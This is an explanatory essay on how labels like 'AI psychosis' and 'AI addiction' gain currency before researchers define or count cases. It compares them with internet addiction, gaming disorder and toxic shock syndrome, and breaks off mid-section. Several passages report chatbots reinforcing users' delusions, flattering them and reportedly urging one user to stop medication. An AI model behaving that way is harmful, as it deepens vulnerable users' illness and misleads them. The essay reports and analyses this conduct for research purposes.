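# How new AI harms get names before anyone can measure them, and how to estimate their frequency and causes in the meantime

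## How a harm acquires a name before it is measured

A harm label is a name people use for a supposed kind of harm, whether or not anyone has defined or measured it. "AI psychosis" and "AI addiction" are recent examples. Journalists, users or a single clinician usually supply the name. Researchers then define the harm, count cases and test whether the technology causes it, sometimes years later. In the meantime, patients, doctors, companies and legislators have to decide what to do without knowing the harm's size or causes.

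"AI psychosis" has more data behind it than most such labels. People use the term when someone loses touch with reality during a period of heavy chatbot use. Psychosis is a group of symptoms, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) lists the major ones as delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thoughts. A delusion is a false belief held despite evidence against it, and a hallucination is seeing or hearing something that is not there. The many possible causes of psychosis include schizophrenia, drugs, trauma, fever and lack of sleep. Researchers who want to describe the new cases without blaming the chatbot write "AI-associated psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use.

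### From a hypothesis to hospital records, 2023 to 2026

The idea that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis is older than the label. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT launched. He had been trying out chatbots himself, and in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* he describes the worry as a gut feeling. According to Dolan (2025) in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, he reasoned that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could unsettle a vulnerable person, especially if the machine kept confirming far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he invented examples, including a user who thought a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot and another who believed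 he had devised a plan to save the planet with ChatGPT's help. In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) conceded that the concern had at first been mere speculation.

Press stories began to appear in spring 2025. In May *Rolling Stone* published accounts from people, some of them Reddit users, whose partners had come to believe that ChatGPT was divine or had chosen them for a mission. Tangermann retold the story for the technology site Futurism in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, using the name "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" and asking readers to send in their own cases. *The New York Times* followed on 13 June with a story that included a Manhattan accountant who had talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day and said it had urged him to stop his medication. Later that month Futurism reported that some users had ended up in psychiatric hospitals or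 in jail. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*, that story refers to "what's being called 'ChatGPT psychosis'" without attributing the name to anyone.

The shorter form, "AI psychosis", took over in August. On the 20th, the BBC's *Microsoft boss troubled by rise in reports of 'AI psychosis'* reported a warning from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, and described the phrase as a non-clinical term. A *Washington Post* article from the same week, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), dated the viral posts bearing the label to "recent weeks". Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the *Post* that he had admitted a dozen people that year with psychosis following long hours with chatbots.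 Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said the field had many anecdotes and too little evidence to understand them. By 23 September the term had reached the American Dialect Society's mailing list, where O'Toole's *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (2025) recorded it as recent and noted one professor's complaint that it was the wrong name.

Østergaard had meanwhile returned to the subject in an editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025), which the journal received on 24 July and accepted two days later. He described messages from users, relatives and journalists about episodes much like the ones he had imagined, and he asked for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments. He told his university that he was quite certain chatbots could cause delusions, but added that his "personal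 opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone had tested the hypothesis.

OpenAI released the first company figures on 27 October 2025 with *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimating the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At about the same time, UCSF psychiatrists published what López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes as probably the first clinically described case in a peer-reviewed journal. Studies of hospital records came next. Østergaard's group released a study of Danish patients as a preprint in November 2025, and Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reported its journal publication the following February. On 7 October 2026, some seventeen months after the first headlines and more than three years after the hypothesis, *JAMA Psychiatry* published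 a study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions and then searched the records for others, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

### Complaint, label, case definition, diagnosis

People have used the term "AI psychosis" in several ways since the summer of 2025, and the example of one person the BBC interviewed helps distinguish them.

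Hugh, from Scotland, asked ChatGPT for help with what he felt was an unfair dismissal. The chatbot gave practical advice at first, but as he told it more, it predicted a large payout and eventually a book and film worth over £5 million. He cancelled an appointment with an advice service because he thought he already knew everything he needed. He had other mental health problems at the time and later had a breakdown. After taking medication, he realised that he had lost touch with reality, but he does not blame the chatbot.

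That account is a complaint, which here means one person's story of something that went wrong, told by that person or by someone close to them. Complaints can be filed and catalogued even if no one agrees on what they are complaints of. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, logged Futurism's June 2025 story *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* under a heading about chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions.

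A label groups complaints together without a rule for which ones belong. The BBC's explanation of "AI psychosis" included people who had formed romantic relationships with chatbots. A psychiatrist in the *Washington Post* article thought the common element was difficulty telling what is real. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) warn that people may already be applying the term to intense emotional dependence, and that it may be becoming slang for ordinary heavy use or software errors. Some researchers knowingly use the label loosely. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) use it as a description and state that they are not proposing a new syndrome.

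A case definition is a written rule for deciding who counts as a case. A working definition is a provisional one, made for research or surveillance. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), the Vanderbilt study, counted only patients who had both a documented psychotic disorder and chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. Whether Hugh would qualify depends on what his doctors wrote down, which the BBC does not report. Many people given the label in the press might not meet the study's definition, and some patients who do meet it have presumably never heard of the label.

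A recognised diagnosis is an entry in one of the two manuals that clinicians use worldwide. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and the World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine. Neither lists AI psychosis, so a doctor who sees such a patient today records a listed diagnosis, such as the ICD's "acute and transient psychotic disorder", which Au Yeung and colleagues think could describe some of these episodes. Statistics built from diagnosis codes therefore cannot show AI-associated psychosis, and researchers have to read patients' notes instead. When the supposed harm is in a model's behaviour rather than in anyone's health, the equivalent of a diagnosis is a technical standard, which is an agreed test and scoring method.

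The manuals do define the symptoms. The current DSM defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence, and the ICD adds that they must not be normal in the person's culture. Any case definition also has to take a position on mania, a state of abnormally elated mood with inflated self-esteem, racing thoughts, constant talking and very little sleep, typical of bipolar disorder. Some people with mania also have delusions, and Østergaard suspects that this was true in a few of the widely reported chatbot cases. Others have mania without psychosis, so a definition that requires psychosis would exclude them even if chatbot use had kept them awake all night.

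When a patient's file records both a first episode of psychosis and heavy chatbot use, the psychosis may have started first, so the file alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission when he entered a first-episode programme. His long evenings alone with an AI system came after the diagnosis, while he was on medication.

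### Why the name comes first

In practice, people name a harm before they count it, because nobody can collect cases until people know what to report. A woman whose husband thinks he has brought a chatbot to life has a family crisis, but she may not think of it as a health problem, let alone one that other families have had. Once the problem has a name, she can learn that others have seen the same thing, search for it and describe it to a doctor.

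The history above has several examples of this. Futurism and the BBC both used their articles to ask readers for more stories. Østergaard heard from users and families only after his editorial let them know whom to contact. Dolan reports that monthly views of that editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage grew rapidly.

Clinicians also need a prompt to ask about chatbots. The Vanderbilt team searched notes going back to December 2022 for AI-related keywords, but such a search finds chatbot use only if someone asked about it and wrote down the answer. Au Yeung and colleagues want doctors to ask about chatbot use whenever they assess new psychosis or mania, as they already ask about drugs and alcohol. They also think a widely known label can help clinicians identify a pattern they would otherwise miss.

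John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, however, thinks the label is now a hindrance. In The Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* he recalls that the news led him to expect a wave of patients, who never came. He says people apply the term whenever AI is involved at all, which makes it harder to notice anyone whom a chatbot really has made ill. Both views seem right about different stages of the work, because a loose name helps researchers collect reports but is little use for sorting them afterwards.

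Reports that accumulate in this way are a signal, meaning a pattern that justifies investigation but does not show how frequent the harm is or what causes it. The surge of reports in May and June 2025 has two possible explanations. People had just acquired a name for the experience, which would raise the number of reports even if nothing else had changed. OpenAI had also just withdrawn a ChatGPT update that users found excessively flattering, and that update may have produced more episodes. Such flattery is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter users when this is not warranted. The name and the update's withdrawal came within weeks of each other, so the reports alone cannot show how much the name or the update contributed to the surge.

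### The vocabulary of counting

Five terms from epidemiology, the study of how illness is distributed in populations, are enough to explain what counting a new harm would require. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a country has 50,000 heavy chatbot users, and 200 of them have psychosis on 1 January. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period, so here it is 200 in 50,000, or 0.4%. Over the next twelve months, another 20 heavy users develop psychosis for the first time. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population per unit of time, so here it is 20 a year among 50,000 people, or 40 per 100,000 per year.

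The 20 new cases are the numerator, and the 50,000 people among whom they arose are the denominator. Changing either number changes the rate, even if nobody's health is different. Dividing the same 20 cases by all one million users lowers the rate to 2 per 100,000. If the case definition also includes 30 people who were already ill and got worse, the numerator rises from 20 to 50.

The background rate, or base rate, is how often the outcome would occur without the suspected cause. If 30 in every 100,000 similar people who never use a chatbot develop psychosis each year, then about 15 of the heavy users would have fallen ill anyway. The excess is about 5, which is small enough to be chance. A newspaper could print accurate stories about all 20 new patients, with transcripts, and readers still could not tell which of them would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

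Sakata's dozen admissions lack a denominator. The article gives neither the number of people he admitted for psychosis that year nor the share of them who used chatbots without any apparent connection to their illness. Au Yeung and colleagues make the same point about published cases in general. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists and journals, and data are lacking on the many people who use chatbots intensively without visible harm.

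### What the label leaves open

Once a name like this is in use, researchers still need to work out what counts as a case, how many cases there are, and what causes them.

Researchers partly choose what counts as a case. They may have good reasons to include or leave out mania, the worsening of an existing illness, or a romantic attachment that stops short of delusion. Until they state their definitions, two researchers can report very different numbers and both be correct.

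The number of cases depends on that choice and on where one looks. Sakata counted a dozen admissions, Vanderbilt's clinicians noticed a rise, and Torous saw no wave in his own clinic. These impressions come from different hospitals and do not contradict one another.

The cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists behind the UCSF case report, describes three possibilities in López González's article. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis that has already begun, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, although the showers do not cause the mania. A chatbot may also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or be more severe. The woman in the UCSF report had no history of psychosis. She had gone several days without sleep,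 was taking a prescribed stimulant and was inclined to magical thinking, and the chatbot told her that she was not crazy. Her chat logs cannot be used to determine what would have happened to her without it.

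## Internet addiction: from a parody in 1995 to a narrower diagnosis, and its repetition with AI

The label "internet addiction" started as a joke more than thirty years ago. Hundreds of studies have followed, but neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists it as a disorder, although both now describe a narrower condition that concerns video games. Researchers have begun to measure "AI addiction" too, often with questionnaires adapted from those used in the earlier studies.

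### A joke that people took seriously

In March 1995 Ivan Goldberg, a psychiatrist in Manhattan, announced an email support group for people with "Internet Addiction Disorder" and gave what he called the official diagnostic criteria (Goldberg, 1995, *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg*). A diagnosis required at least three of seven symptoms within the same twelve months, along with significant impairment or distress. The symptoms included tolerance, or needing more and more time online to get the same satisfaction, and withdrawal, with signs such as anxiety and dreams about the internet. Goldberg's examples of time lost to the habit included trying new web browsers. Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* mentions a further symptom, "voluntary or involuntary typing movements".

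Goldberg was making fun of the DSM by taking its definition of substance dependence, including the rule of three symptoms out of seven, and replacing the drug with the internet. Some colleagues nevertheless wrote back to say they had the disorder, and hundreds of people decided that they were addicts. According to Scientific American's *Internet Addiction*, Goldberg told *The New Yorker* in 1997 that a support group for internet addicts made about as much sense as one for coughers. People cough because of colds, asthma or lung cancer, which need different treatments.

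Readers who recognised themselves in the list may well have had real problems, but the criteria were easy to meet. A keen user in 1995 who often stayed online longer than planned, had tried to cut down and spent a lot of time on internet-related hobbies had three of the seven symptoms. Nobody recorded how many readers did not recognise themselves in the list.

Some later researchers took Goldberg's parody seriously. The 2025 paper *The effect of physical activities on internet addiction in college students* refers to "Goldberg's seminal work", and the 2024 meta-analysis *Relationship between loneliness and internet addiction* credits him with the theory that excessive internet use is a way of relieving stress.

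### Eight questions borrowed from gambling

Kimberly Young, an American psychologist, treated internet addiction as a serious problem from the start. In 1996 she published a study based on eight yes-or-no questions, which she reprinted and discussed in a guide for clinicians, Young (1999), *Internet Addiction*. The questions cover preoccupation with the internet, needing more and more time online, repeatedly failing to cut back, restlessness or low mood when trying to cut back, and staying online longer than intended. They also cover risking a relationship, job or course of study, lying about internet use, and going online to escape problems. Anyone who answered yes to five or more counted as addicted, unless a manic episode explained the behaviour better.

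The DSM had no entry for internet use, so Young adapted the diagnosis she thought closest, pathological gambling. That diagnosis required five of ten criteria, and Young kept the threshold of five but shortened the list to eight. She considered five yes answers enough to separate normal from addictive use, but acknowledged that the scale's construct validity, or how well it measures what it is named after, needed further study.

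One reason for doubt is that a gambler who keeps playing for longer than intended usually loses money, while someone who stays online longer than intended may be reading, working or talking to a sister abroad. Young recognised that the internet had practical benefits, but she saw them as a difficulty for diagnosis because patients could use work or study to excuse their habit. Those benefits also make it easier to mistake a useful habit for an addiction.

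Young was also concerned about patients who went untreated because their problem had no recognised name. She describes Evelyn, a 48-year-old executive secretary who could not stop using chat rooms at work and sought help from her employer's assistance programme. The therapist did not think internet addiction was a legitimate disorder and dismissed her case. A few weeks later, her employer fired her after discovering that she spent nearly half her working time online for purposes unrelated to her job.

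Researchers still disagree about who introduced the concept. Many credit Young, but the psychologist Mark Griffiths and a colleague object in *Internet addiction among young Bangladeshi adults* (Griffiths and Mamun, 2020) that Griffiths's first paper on internet addiction came out in November 1996, a month before Young's. He had also written about "technological addictions" in February 1995, a few weeks before Goldberg's message, and about internet addiction for a general readership that April. Young cites a 1991 study of computer addiction in England. Who came first depends on whether one means the idea, the phrase or the first journal article.

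Before the matter was settled, OReilly (1996) told readers of the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, in *Internet addiction*, that a new disorder had entered the medical lexicon. He had done all his research online and joked that this might put him at risk.

Nobody had yet counted cases in a representative sample. Maressa Hecht Orzack, who founded a clinic for computer addiction at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts, told Harvard Magazine that perhaps 4% of the 20 million Americans then online were addicted. That would be 800,000 people, but she and others had based the 4% on rates of alcoholism. According to an article in Psychiatric Times later in the decade, there had been no epidemiological studies of computer addiction, only online surveys and studies of selected groups. Young had recruited some of her first respondents through online support groups for internet addiction, including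 Goldberg's.

### From the internet to video games

By 2008 some psychiatrists wanted an official diagnosis. As Konnikova recounts in *Is Internet Addiction a Real Thing?*, Jerald Block argued in an editorial in *The American Journal of Psychiatry* that internet addiction belonged in the next edition of the DSM. He described it as resistant to treatment, with significant risks and high relapse rates.

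Allen Frances, who had led the preparation of the previous edition, disagreed. In *Internet Addiction*, published in Psychiatric Times, he accepted that a small minority of users were stuck in a joyless and self-destructive pattern, but he thought no available definition could pick them out without also including many people who were doing fine. He compared internet addiction to caffeine addiction, which his team had left out of the manual because millions of people depend on coffee and it causes most of them so little trouble. He also worried that doctors who used the new label might miss other illnesses, such as depression in a man who spends all day online.

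As a compromise, the fifth edition of the DSM, published in 2013, placed "internet gaming disorder" in an appendix of conditions that needed further research. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* (Darvesh, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists the nine proposed criteria, at least five of which are required for a diagnosis: preoccupation with gaming, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, failed attempts to stop or cut down, loss of interest in other activities, continued gaming despite negative consequences, deceiving others about it, gaming to escape a bad mood, and jeopardising or losing a relationship, job or educational opportunity.

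A rule of this kind can group people who have little in common. Two players can each have five of the nine symptoms and share only one of them. Of the 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, 93 leave out the last criterion, which covers relationships, work and education. The DSM definition also requires significant impairment or distress, but a questionnaire that only adds up nine answers does not check for it.

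The WHO took a stricter approach with "gaming disorder", which it included in the ICD's eleventh revision (ICD-11) in 2018. The diagnosis requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, online or offline, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates it despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair family life, education, work or another important area. It normally has to last at least twelve months, although a doctor can diagnose severe cases sooner. Doctors could begin using ICD-11 in January 2022.

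| Definition | Behaviour | Symptoms needed | Must it harm the person's life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's parody, 1995 | Internet use | 3 of 7 | Yes, or cause distress |
| Young's questionnaire, 1996 | Internet use | 5 of 8 | No, although one question asks about it |
| Internet gaming disorder, DSM-5, 2013 | Internet games | 5 of 9 | Yes, or cause distress |
| Gaming disorder, ICD-11, 2018 | Games, online or offline | 3 of 3 | Yes |

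Goldberg's joke diagnosis was in one respect more carefully defined than Young's later, serious questionnaire, because it required impairment or distress.

### How the estimates came to range from 0.21% to 57.5%

The WHO commissioned Darvesh and her colleagues to find out how common internet gaming disorder and gaming disorder were. By July 2018 they had found 160 studies of internet gaming disorder, which used 35 different methods to identify cases. Estimates of its prevalence in general populations ranged from 0.21% to 57.50%. They found no prevalence studies of gaming disorder as the ICD defines it, so it entered the ICD before anyone had published an estimate of how common it was.

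Part of such a range could reflect real differences between countries and age groups, but it seems unlikely that gaming disorder is more than 250 times as common in one general population as in another. The choice of cutoff alone can change a rate a great deal. In one of the Bangladeshi surveys of internet addiction that Griffiths and Mamun tabulate, Jahan and colleagues asked 390 medical students in Dhaka nine yes-or-no questions. They classed students with seven or more yes answers as severely addicted and those with four to six as moderately addicted. About 75 students were severely addicted by this measure and 192 moderately.

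Counting only the severe group as addicted gives a rate of 75 in 390 students, or 19.3%. Counting the moderate group too gives 267 in 390, or 68.5%, from the same answers. A cutoff of five, as in Young's questionnaire, would give a rate between the two.

Researchers have also used different cutoffs with the Internet Addiction Test, a longer questionnaire that Young developed later. Its 20 questions yield a score of up to 100. Hassan and colleagues treated a score of 50 as addiction and reported a rate of 27.1% among 454 Bangladeshi adults. Griffiths and Mamun point out that Young originally suggested a score above 80, and they consider it implausible that a quarter of Bangladeshi adults are addicted. Mostafa and colleagues set the cutoff at 80, and about 1% of their 379 students reached it. Different cutoffs can't explain all of the variation, because Uddin and colleagues also used 80 with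 students in Dhaka and reported severe addiction in more than 44% of both men and women. An error in scoring or reporting seems more likely than a real difference of that size.

For the gaming studies in their review, Darvesh and colleagues recorded only results based on at least five of the nine criteria, but that still left room for choice in deciding whether a player met each one. In one study, the rate depended on whether "somewhat" agreeing with a statement counted as having that symptom. The reviewers counted only players who strongly agreed.

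The borrowed criteria are another source of variation. Preoccupation is worrying in someone who takes heroin, but a teenager who thinks about a game during lessons may just enjoy it. Playing to relieve a bad mood is also common among people with no disorder. Each research group has to turn such criteria into questions, and a small change in wording can cause many enthusiastic players to be counted as having a disorder.

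Estimates also depend on whom researchers ask. If they advertise a survey about gaming addiction on a gaming forum, people who play a lot or worry about their playing are more likely to reply, so the resulting percentage may be much higher than the rate among all players or in the whole population. In Poon, Soh and colleagues (2026), *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder*, the typical estimate was 8.2% among gamers and 3.1% in the general population, although the gap varied a lot between meta-analyses.

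*Meta-Analysis of Internet Gaming Disorder Prevalence* (Zhou, Morita and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies and indicates how large some of these effects are. The overall prevalence was 6.7%. Studies with fewer than 1,000 participants gave 9.7%, and larger ones 4.9%. Studies that used the DSM criteria gave 7.9%, against 3% for the ICD criteria. But the studies using each manual also differed in their questionnaires and participants, so this comparison isolates the effect of the criteria less well than the Dhaka example does. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with certain results are more likely to be published. Adjusting for it lowered the overall estimate from 6.7% to 3.3%.

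Poon and colleagues have since summarised nine meta-analyses, and the median of the nine estimates was 6.20%. They state that this is a simple midpoint, which gives a small meta-analysis as much weight as a large one. More importantly, their cases include people who scored above a threshold on a questionnaire without ever seeing a clinician. The median therefore describes roughly how many people screen positive, and the abstract's conclusion that the disorder "affects a sizeable proportion of the population" is too strong.

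The estimate for the older label is another reason for caution. Griffiths and Mamun cite a worldwide estimate of 6% for internet addiction, from a meta-analysis covering 89,281 people in 31 countries. If internet gaming disorder is one form of internet addiction, it should be considerably rarer. Its estimated rate is almost the same, which suggests that the questionnaires use different cutoffs.

### The dispute over the ICD entry

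In *Scholars' Open Debate Paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder Proposal* (2017), Espen Aarseth and 25 other scholars asked the WHO to withdraw its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder, which it later adopted. They agreed that problematic gaming deserved attention, but objected that the research was of low quality, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms or how to assess them. They also expected a formal diagnosis to do harm. Doctors might treat healthy children, millions of ordinary players might face stigma, and researchers might try to confirm the disorder instead of asking where normal play ends.

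Joël Billieux and colleagues replied the same year in *Functional Impairment Matters in the Screening and Diagnosis of Gaming Disorder* that the ICD definition already protected healthy players, since nobody could receive the diagnosis without significant impairment. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues added in *Including Gaming Disorder in the ICD-11* (2018) that the WHO should base its decision on clinical evidence and public health needs. People were already seeking treatment, and a diagnosis would make it easier to provide. They also warned that the games industry had an interest in denying that there was a problem.

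Both sides could find support in *Internet Gaming Disorder* (2017), by Andrew Przybylski (one of Aarseth's co-authors), Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama. They surveyed nearly 19,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. More than two-thirds of those who played games reported no symptoms of the disorder, and between 0.3% and 1.0% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis. For the critics, these low figures confirmed that many earlier surveys had overcounted. But a rare disorder can still deserve a diagnosis. Schizophrenia affects fewer than one person in a hundred, and 0.3% of a country of 60 million is 180,000 people.

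Aarseth and his colleagues seem to have been right about the measurements, as later reviews confirm. Billieux's group had a good answer to the worry about healthy players, at least where a clinician checks for impairment. Their answer is less convincing for surveys, where nobody examines the respondent.

The ICD entry does let doctors record gaming disorder, and it gives researchers a definition that enthusiasm and long hours alone do not meet. It also lets them study one particular activity. "Internet use" covers gambling, shopping, messaging and work, and someone who cannot stop doing one of these may have no difficulty with the others.

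It did not settle how common the disorder is, which questionnaire to use, or how often excessive gaming results from another illness. Frances's worry about the depressed man who spends all day online applies equally to one who spends all day gaming. Researchers still publish studies of "internet addiction", the broader label, and the DSM and the ICD still define the gaming condition differently.

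### "ChatGPT addiction"

Research on AI addiction has grown quickly. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) includes 37 studies of problematic AI use, found through a search in July 2025. Three were from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. More than half were about university students, and 17 came from China. Neither manual recognises AI addiction as a disorder, yet *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes it as "widely regarded as an emerging subtype of behavioral addiction".

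Some reported rates of AI dependence are very high. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) cites a study of Chinese adolescents with an average age of about 13, in which 17.14% met the researchers' threshold for AI dependence at first and 24.19% did a semester later. The researchers measured dependence with five questions adapted from ones about smartphone addiction. The sample shrank from 5,057 to 3,843 between the two surveys, so part of the rise could reflect who stayed in the study, unless both percentages come from the pupils who answered twice. The researchers also found that anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but not the reverse, so some of these adolescents may have turned to chatbots because they already felt bad.

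The highest figure Vasiliu cites is from Zimbabwe. *Generative AI dependency* (Revesai, 2025) studied 248 undergraduates at one university and classified 32.7% of them, about 81 students, as showing addictive patterns. The evidence included "compulsive checking", with an average of 18.3 AI interactions a day, but a student revising an essay with a chatbot could send that many messages in an hour. It is more worrying that about two-thirds of the students reported failing to cut down. But Revesai also linked binge use to unreliable access to the internet and to devices, and students who can only get online occasionally have a good reason to use AI heavily when they can. The result may be important for that university, but it is not an estimate for students in general, let alone for all chatbot users.

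The questionnaires for problematic chatbot use are largely adapted from earlier work on other behaviors. Vasiliu lists at least seven. One derives from a scale for addiction to the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and others take their criteria from research on smartphones, social media and gaming. Dagnino and colleagues found a study that had taken seven questions from a scale for addiction to fast food.

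Vasiliu is concerned that this makes the research circular. Suppose researchers assume that AI addiction resembles drug addiction and therefore ask users whether they experience tolerance and withdrawal. Some users will say yes, and the researchers can then report that AI addiction involves both, without having tested whether it has the same structure as drug addiction. Problems peculiar to chatbots, such as distress when an update changes a companion's personality, may not come up.

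In a recent study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, the researchers expected students who depended more on AI to be more inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. These students were less inclined to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the name of the study's scale. The researchers acknowledge that the scale does not measure addiction in the narrow clinical sense. Its questions cover such things as insecurity without AI and fear of being replaced, so high scorers may include students who are simply more involved in their work.

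### Critics of the new label, and a reply

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux had similar worries when they wrote *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025). They identified at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and research on chatbots had not provided it. They feared the label would lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

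Billieux had defended the gaming disorder diagnosis eight years earlier because its definition required functional impairment. He objects to ChatGPT addiction by the same standard, because the studies have not demonstrated any impairment. His critique does not prove that nobody is addicted to a chatbot, although some coverage treated it that way. The Romanian newspaper Bursa stated in the headline of its report, *Study*, that AI chatbots are not addictive.

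Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reply in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also harmful. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people discussed addictive chatbot use. Many described conflict with other parts of their lives, and relapse after trying to stop. The researchers distinguish users who escape into role-play, users who treat the chatbot as a companion, and users who cannot stop asking it questions. The distinction could be useful for treatment, since finding another hobby seemed to help the role-players in particular.

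The posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and suffer for it, but weaker evidence for Shen and colleagues' conclusion that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder. The researchers found the forums by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so most of these users had presumably already decided that addiction was the right description. Goldberg's support group attracted its members in much the same way. Like Sakata's dozen admissions, the posts also have no denominator, so they can't show how common the problem is.

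A case that Vasiliu describes supports Shen's concern about undiagnosed problems. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on a celebrity he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, far less than the 40 to 80 hours a week that Young considered typical of internet addicts, but his sleep and work were suffering and he was under considerable stress. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and to avoid romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days. He would have met a definition of addiction based on impairment but not one based on hours, although his psychiatrist could help him without deciding whether he had an addiction.

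Frances takes a similar position in *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). He thinks it is far too early to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals, even though he compares AI companies to drug dealers and suggests that chatbot dependence is probably lifelong. Nobody could have had the data for that prediction after three years of widespread use. For now, like Au Yeung and colleagues, he wants clinicians to ask new patients about chatbots.

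### What the scales actually ask

Researchers who measure AI addiction mean different things by it. Dagnino and colleagues divide the 37 studies in their review into three main groups. The first group covers compulsive use, meaning that people cannot stop. The second covers reliance, as when students hand over so much of their thinking that their own skills may decline. The third covers emotional dependence, such as attachment to an AI companion. A person may have one of these problems without the others. For example, a programmer might forget how to code without an assistant but feel no attachment to it. Eight of the studies don't define AI addiction.

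Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Some treat "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, and others consider dependence milder. Vasiliu describes a pyramid with problematic use at the bottom, dependence in the middle and addiction at the top. But he defines problematic use as involving impairment or distress and says that dependence need not involve impairment, so it is hard to see why dependence is more severe than problematic use.

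Even when researchers define their subject clearly, their questionnaires may measure something else. Dagnino and colleagues compared each study's stated subject with the wording of its questionnaire. Of the six studies about emotional dependence, four measured compulsive behaviour instead, and only one clearly measured emotional dependence. Some scales combine several ideas in one score. One included questions about whether people found it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, whether it was like an intimate friend, and whether they always preferred it for finding information. Agreeing with the first could be a sign of compulsion and agreeing with the second a sign of attachment, but someone who agrees with the third may only have found that ChatGPT works better than a search engine.

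Averaging the existing rates would not give a meaningful prevalence of AI addiction. The studies that found 17% in China and 33% in Zimbabwe asked different groups of young people different questions, and a high score on either questionnaire does not show that a clinician would find anything wrong.

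## Four earlier labels: two that led to a cause and two that did not hold

After thirty years, researchers still disagree about what internet addiction is and how common it is. Four other labels have had clearer outcomes. Two of them, toxic shock syndrome and EVALI (a lung injury in people who vape), led investigators to a likely cause within a year of the first cluster of reports. Medical bodies eventually rejected excited delirium, a supposed cause of sudden death, and later research did not support journalists' predictions about "crack babies".

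### Toxic shock syndrome

James Todd, a specialist in children's infectious diseases at the University of Colorado, introduced the name "toxic shock syndrome" in November 1978. His seven patients, four girls and three boys aged 8 to 17, had high fever, low blood pressure, vomiting, diarrhoea and a rash followed by peeling skin. According to *Toxic Shock Syndrome* (Donawa, Schmid and Osterholm, 1984), he suspected a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Few doctors recognised the syndrome until January 1980, when health officials in Minnesota and Wisconsin told CDC, the US public health agency, about nine more cases. These patients were adult women, and most had fallen ill during a menstrual period.

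Kathryn Shands, who led CDC's investigation, recalls in CDC's *Defining Moments in MMWR History* (2017) that the agency first created a case definition. In February she met Todd and one of his colleagues, and they worked from the features that his patients and the new patients shared. The version CDC adopted in 1981 had five criteria, which were fever, low blood pressure, rash, peeling skin, and abnormalities in at least three organ systems (Hajjeh, Reingold and colleagues, *Toxic shock syndrome in the United States*, 1999). None involved menstruation or tampons.

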